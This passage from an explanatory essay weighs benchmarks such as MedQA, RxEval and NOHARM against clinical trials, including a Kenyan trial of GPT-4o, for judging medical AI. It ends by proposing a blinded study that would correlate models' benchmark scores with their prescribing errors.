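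The milder claim fits the evidence better. In both Bean's study and the Kenyan trial, a model that performed well on its own made little or no measurable difference to the results that mattered. If systems with modest scores can help patients, selecting systems by benchmark score can also exclude useful ones. This is another reason to use benchmarks only as a coarse filter.

Stored patient records allow comparisons that trials can't make. Anyone with access to the records can give many models the same RxEval questions, or change one detail and run the test again. Nobody is hurt when a model chooses a drug that the patient is allergic to. Rare harms are also hard to detect in live care. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

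Trials are also slow. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results came out in June 2026, when GPT-4o was several generations old. Agweyu and colleagues say their results describe one version of one model. If hospitals had to wait for a trial of every new model, they would always be using outdated ones. Alaa and colleagues, who strongly criticize MedQA, still call public benchmarks "indispensable."

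These are good arguments for building record-based benchmarks, but a fast, safe and repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful during development, so the disagreement is about how much further evidence a hospital needs before it uses a model. Raman and colleagues propose working in stages. Developers would first list what a benchmark assumes about its users and setting, then collect real conversations to check those assumptions, and run trials for questions they can answer only by observing human behavior. A hospital could then limit full trials to major changes in a system and use benchmarks to check smaller updates.

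### The missing study

No study seems to have tested whether models that score higher on MedQA, or on a record-based benchmark such as RxEval or MR-Bench, lead to better prescribing for real patients. Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with stored hospital cases, and Bean and colleagues compared it with people acting out scenarios. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that 31 models' safety scores on NOHARM correlated only moderately with their scores on existing benchmarks. NOHARM is a better stand-in for patient harm than an exam is, but as a benchmark it doesn't measure the care patients receive.

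Existing trials can't show whether scores predict care, because most of them compare one model with no model. The Kenyan trial shows roughly how GPT-4o affected patients in those clinics. It can't show whether a model with a higher RxEval score would have helped them more, since that would require testing several models in the same kind of care.

A hospital could first test this without risk to patients by having ten models write orders for the same current inpatients and hiding those orders from the ward. Pharmacists who don't know which model wrote each order could count the errors, and researchers could then correlate the error rates with the models' scores on RxEval and MedQA. With only ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6, for example, would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The study would also measure errors rather than recovery, and the Penda results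 show that effects on the two can differ widely.
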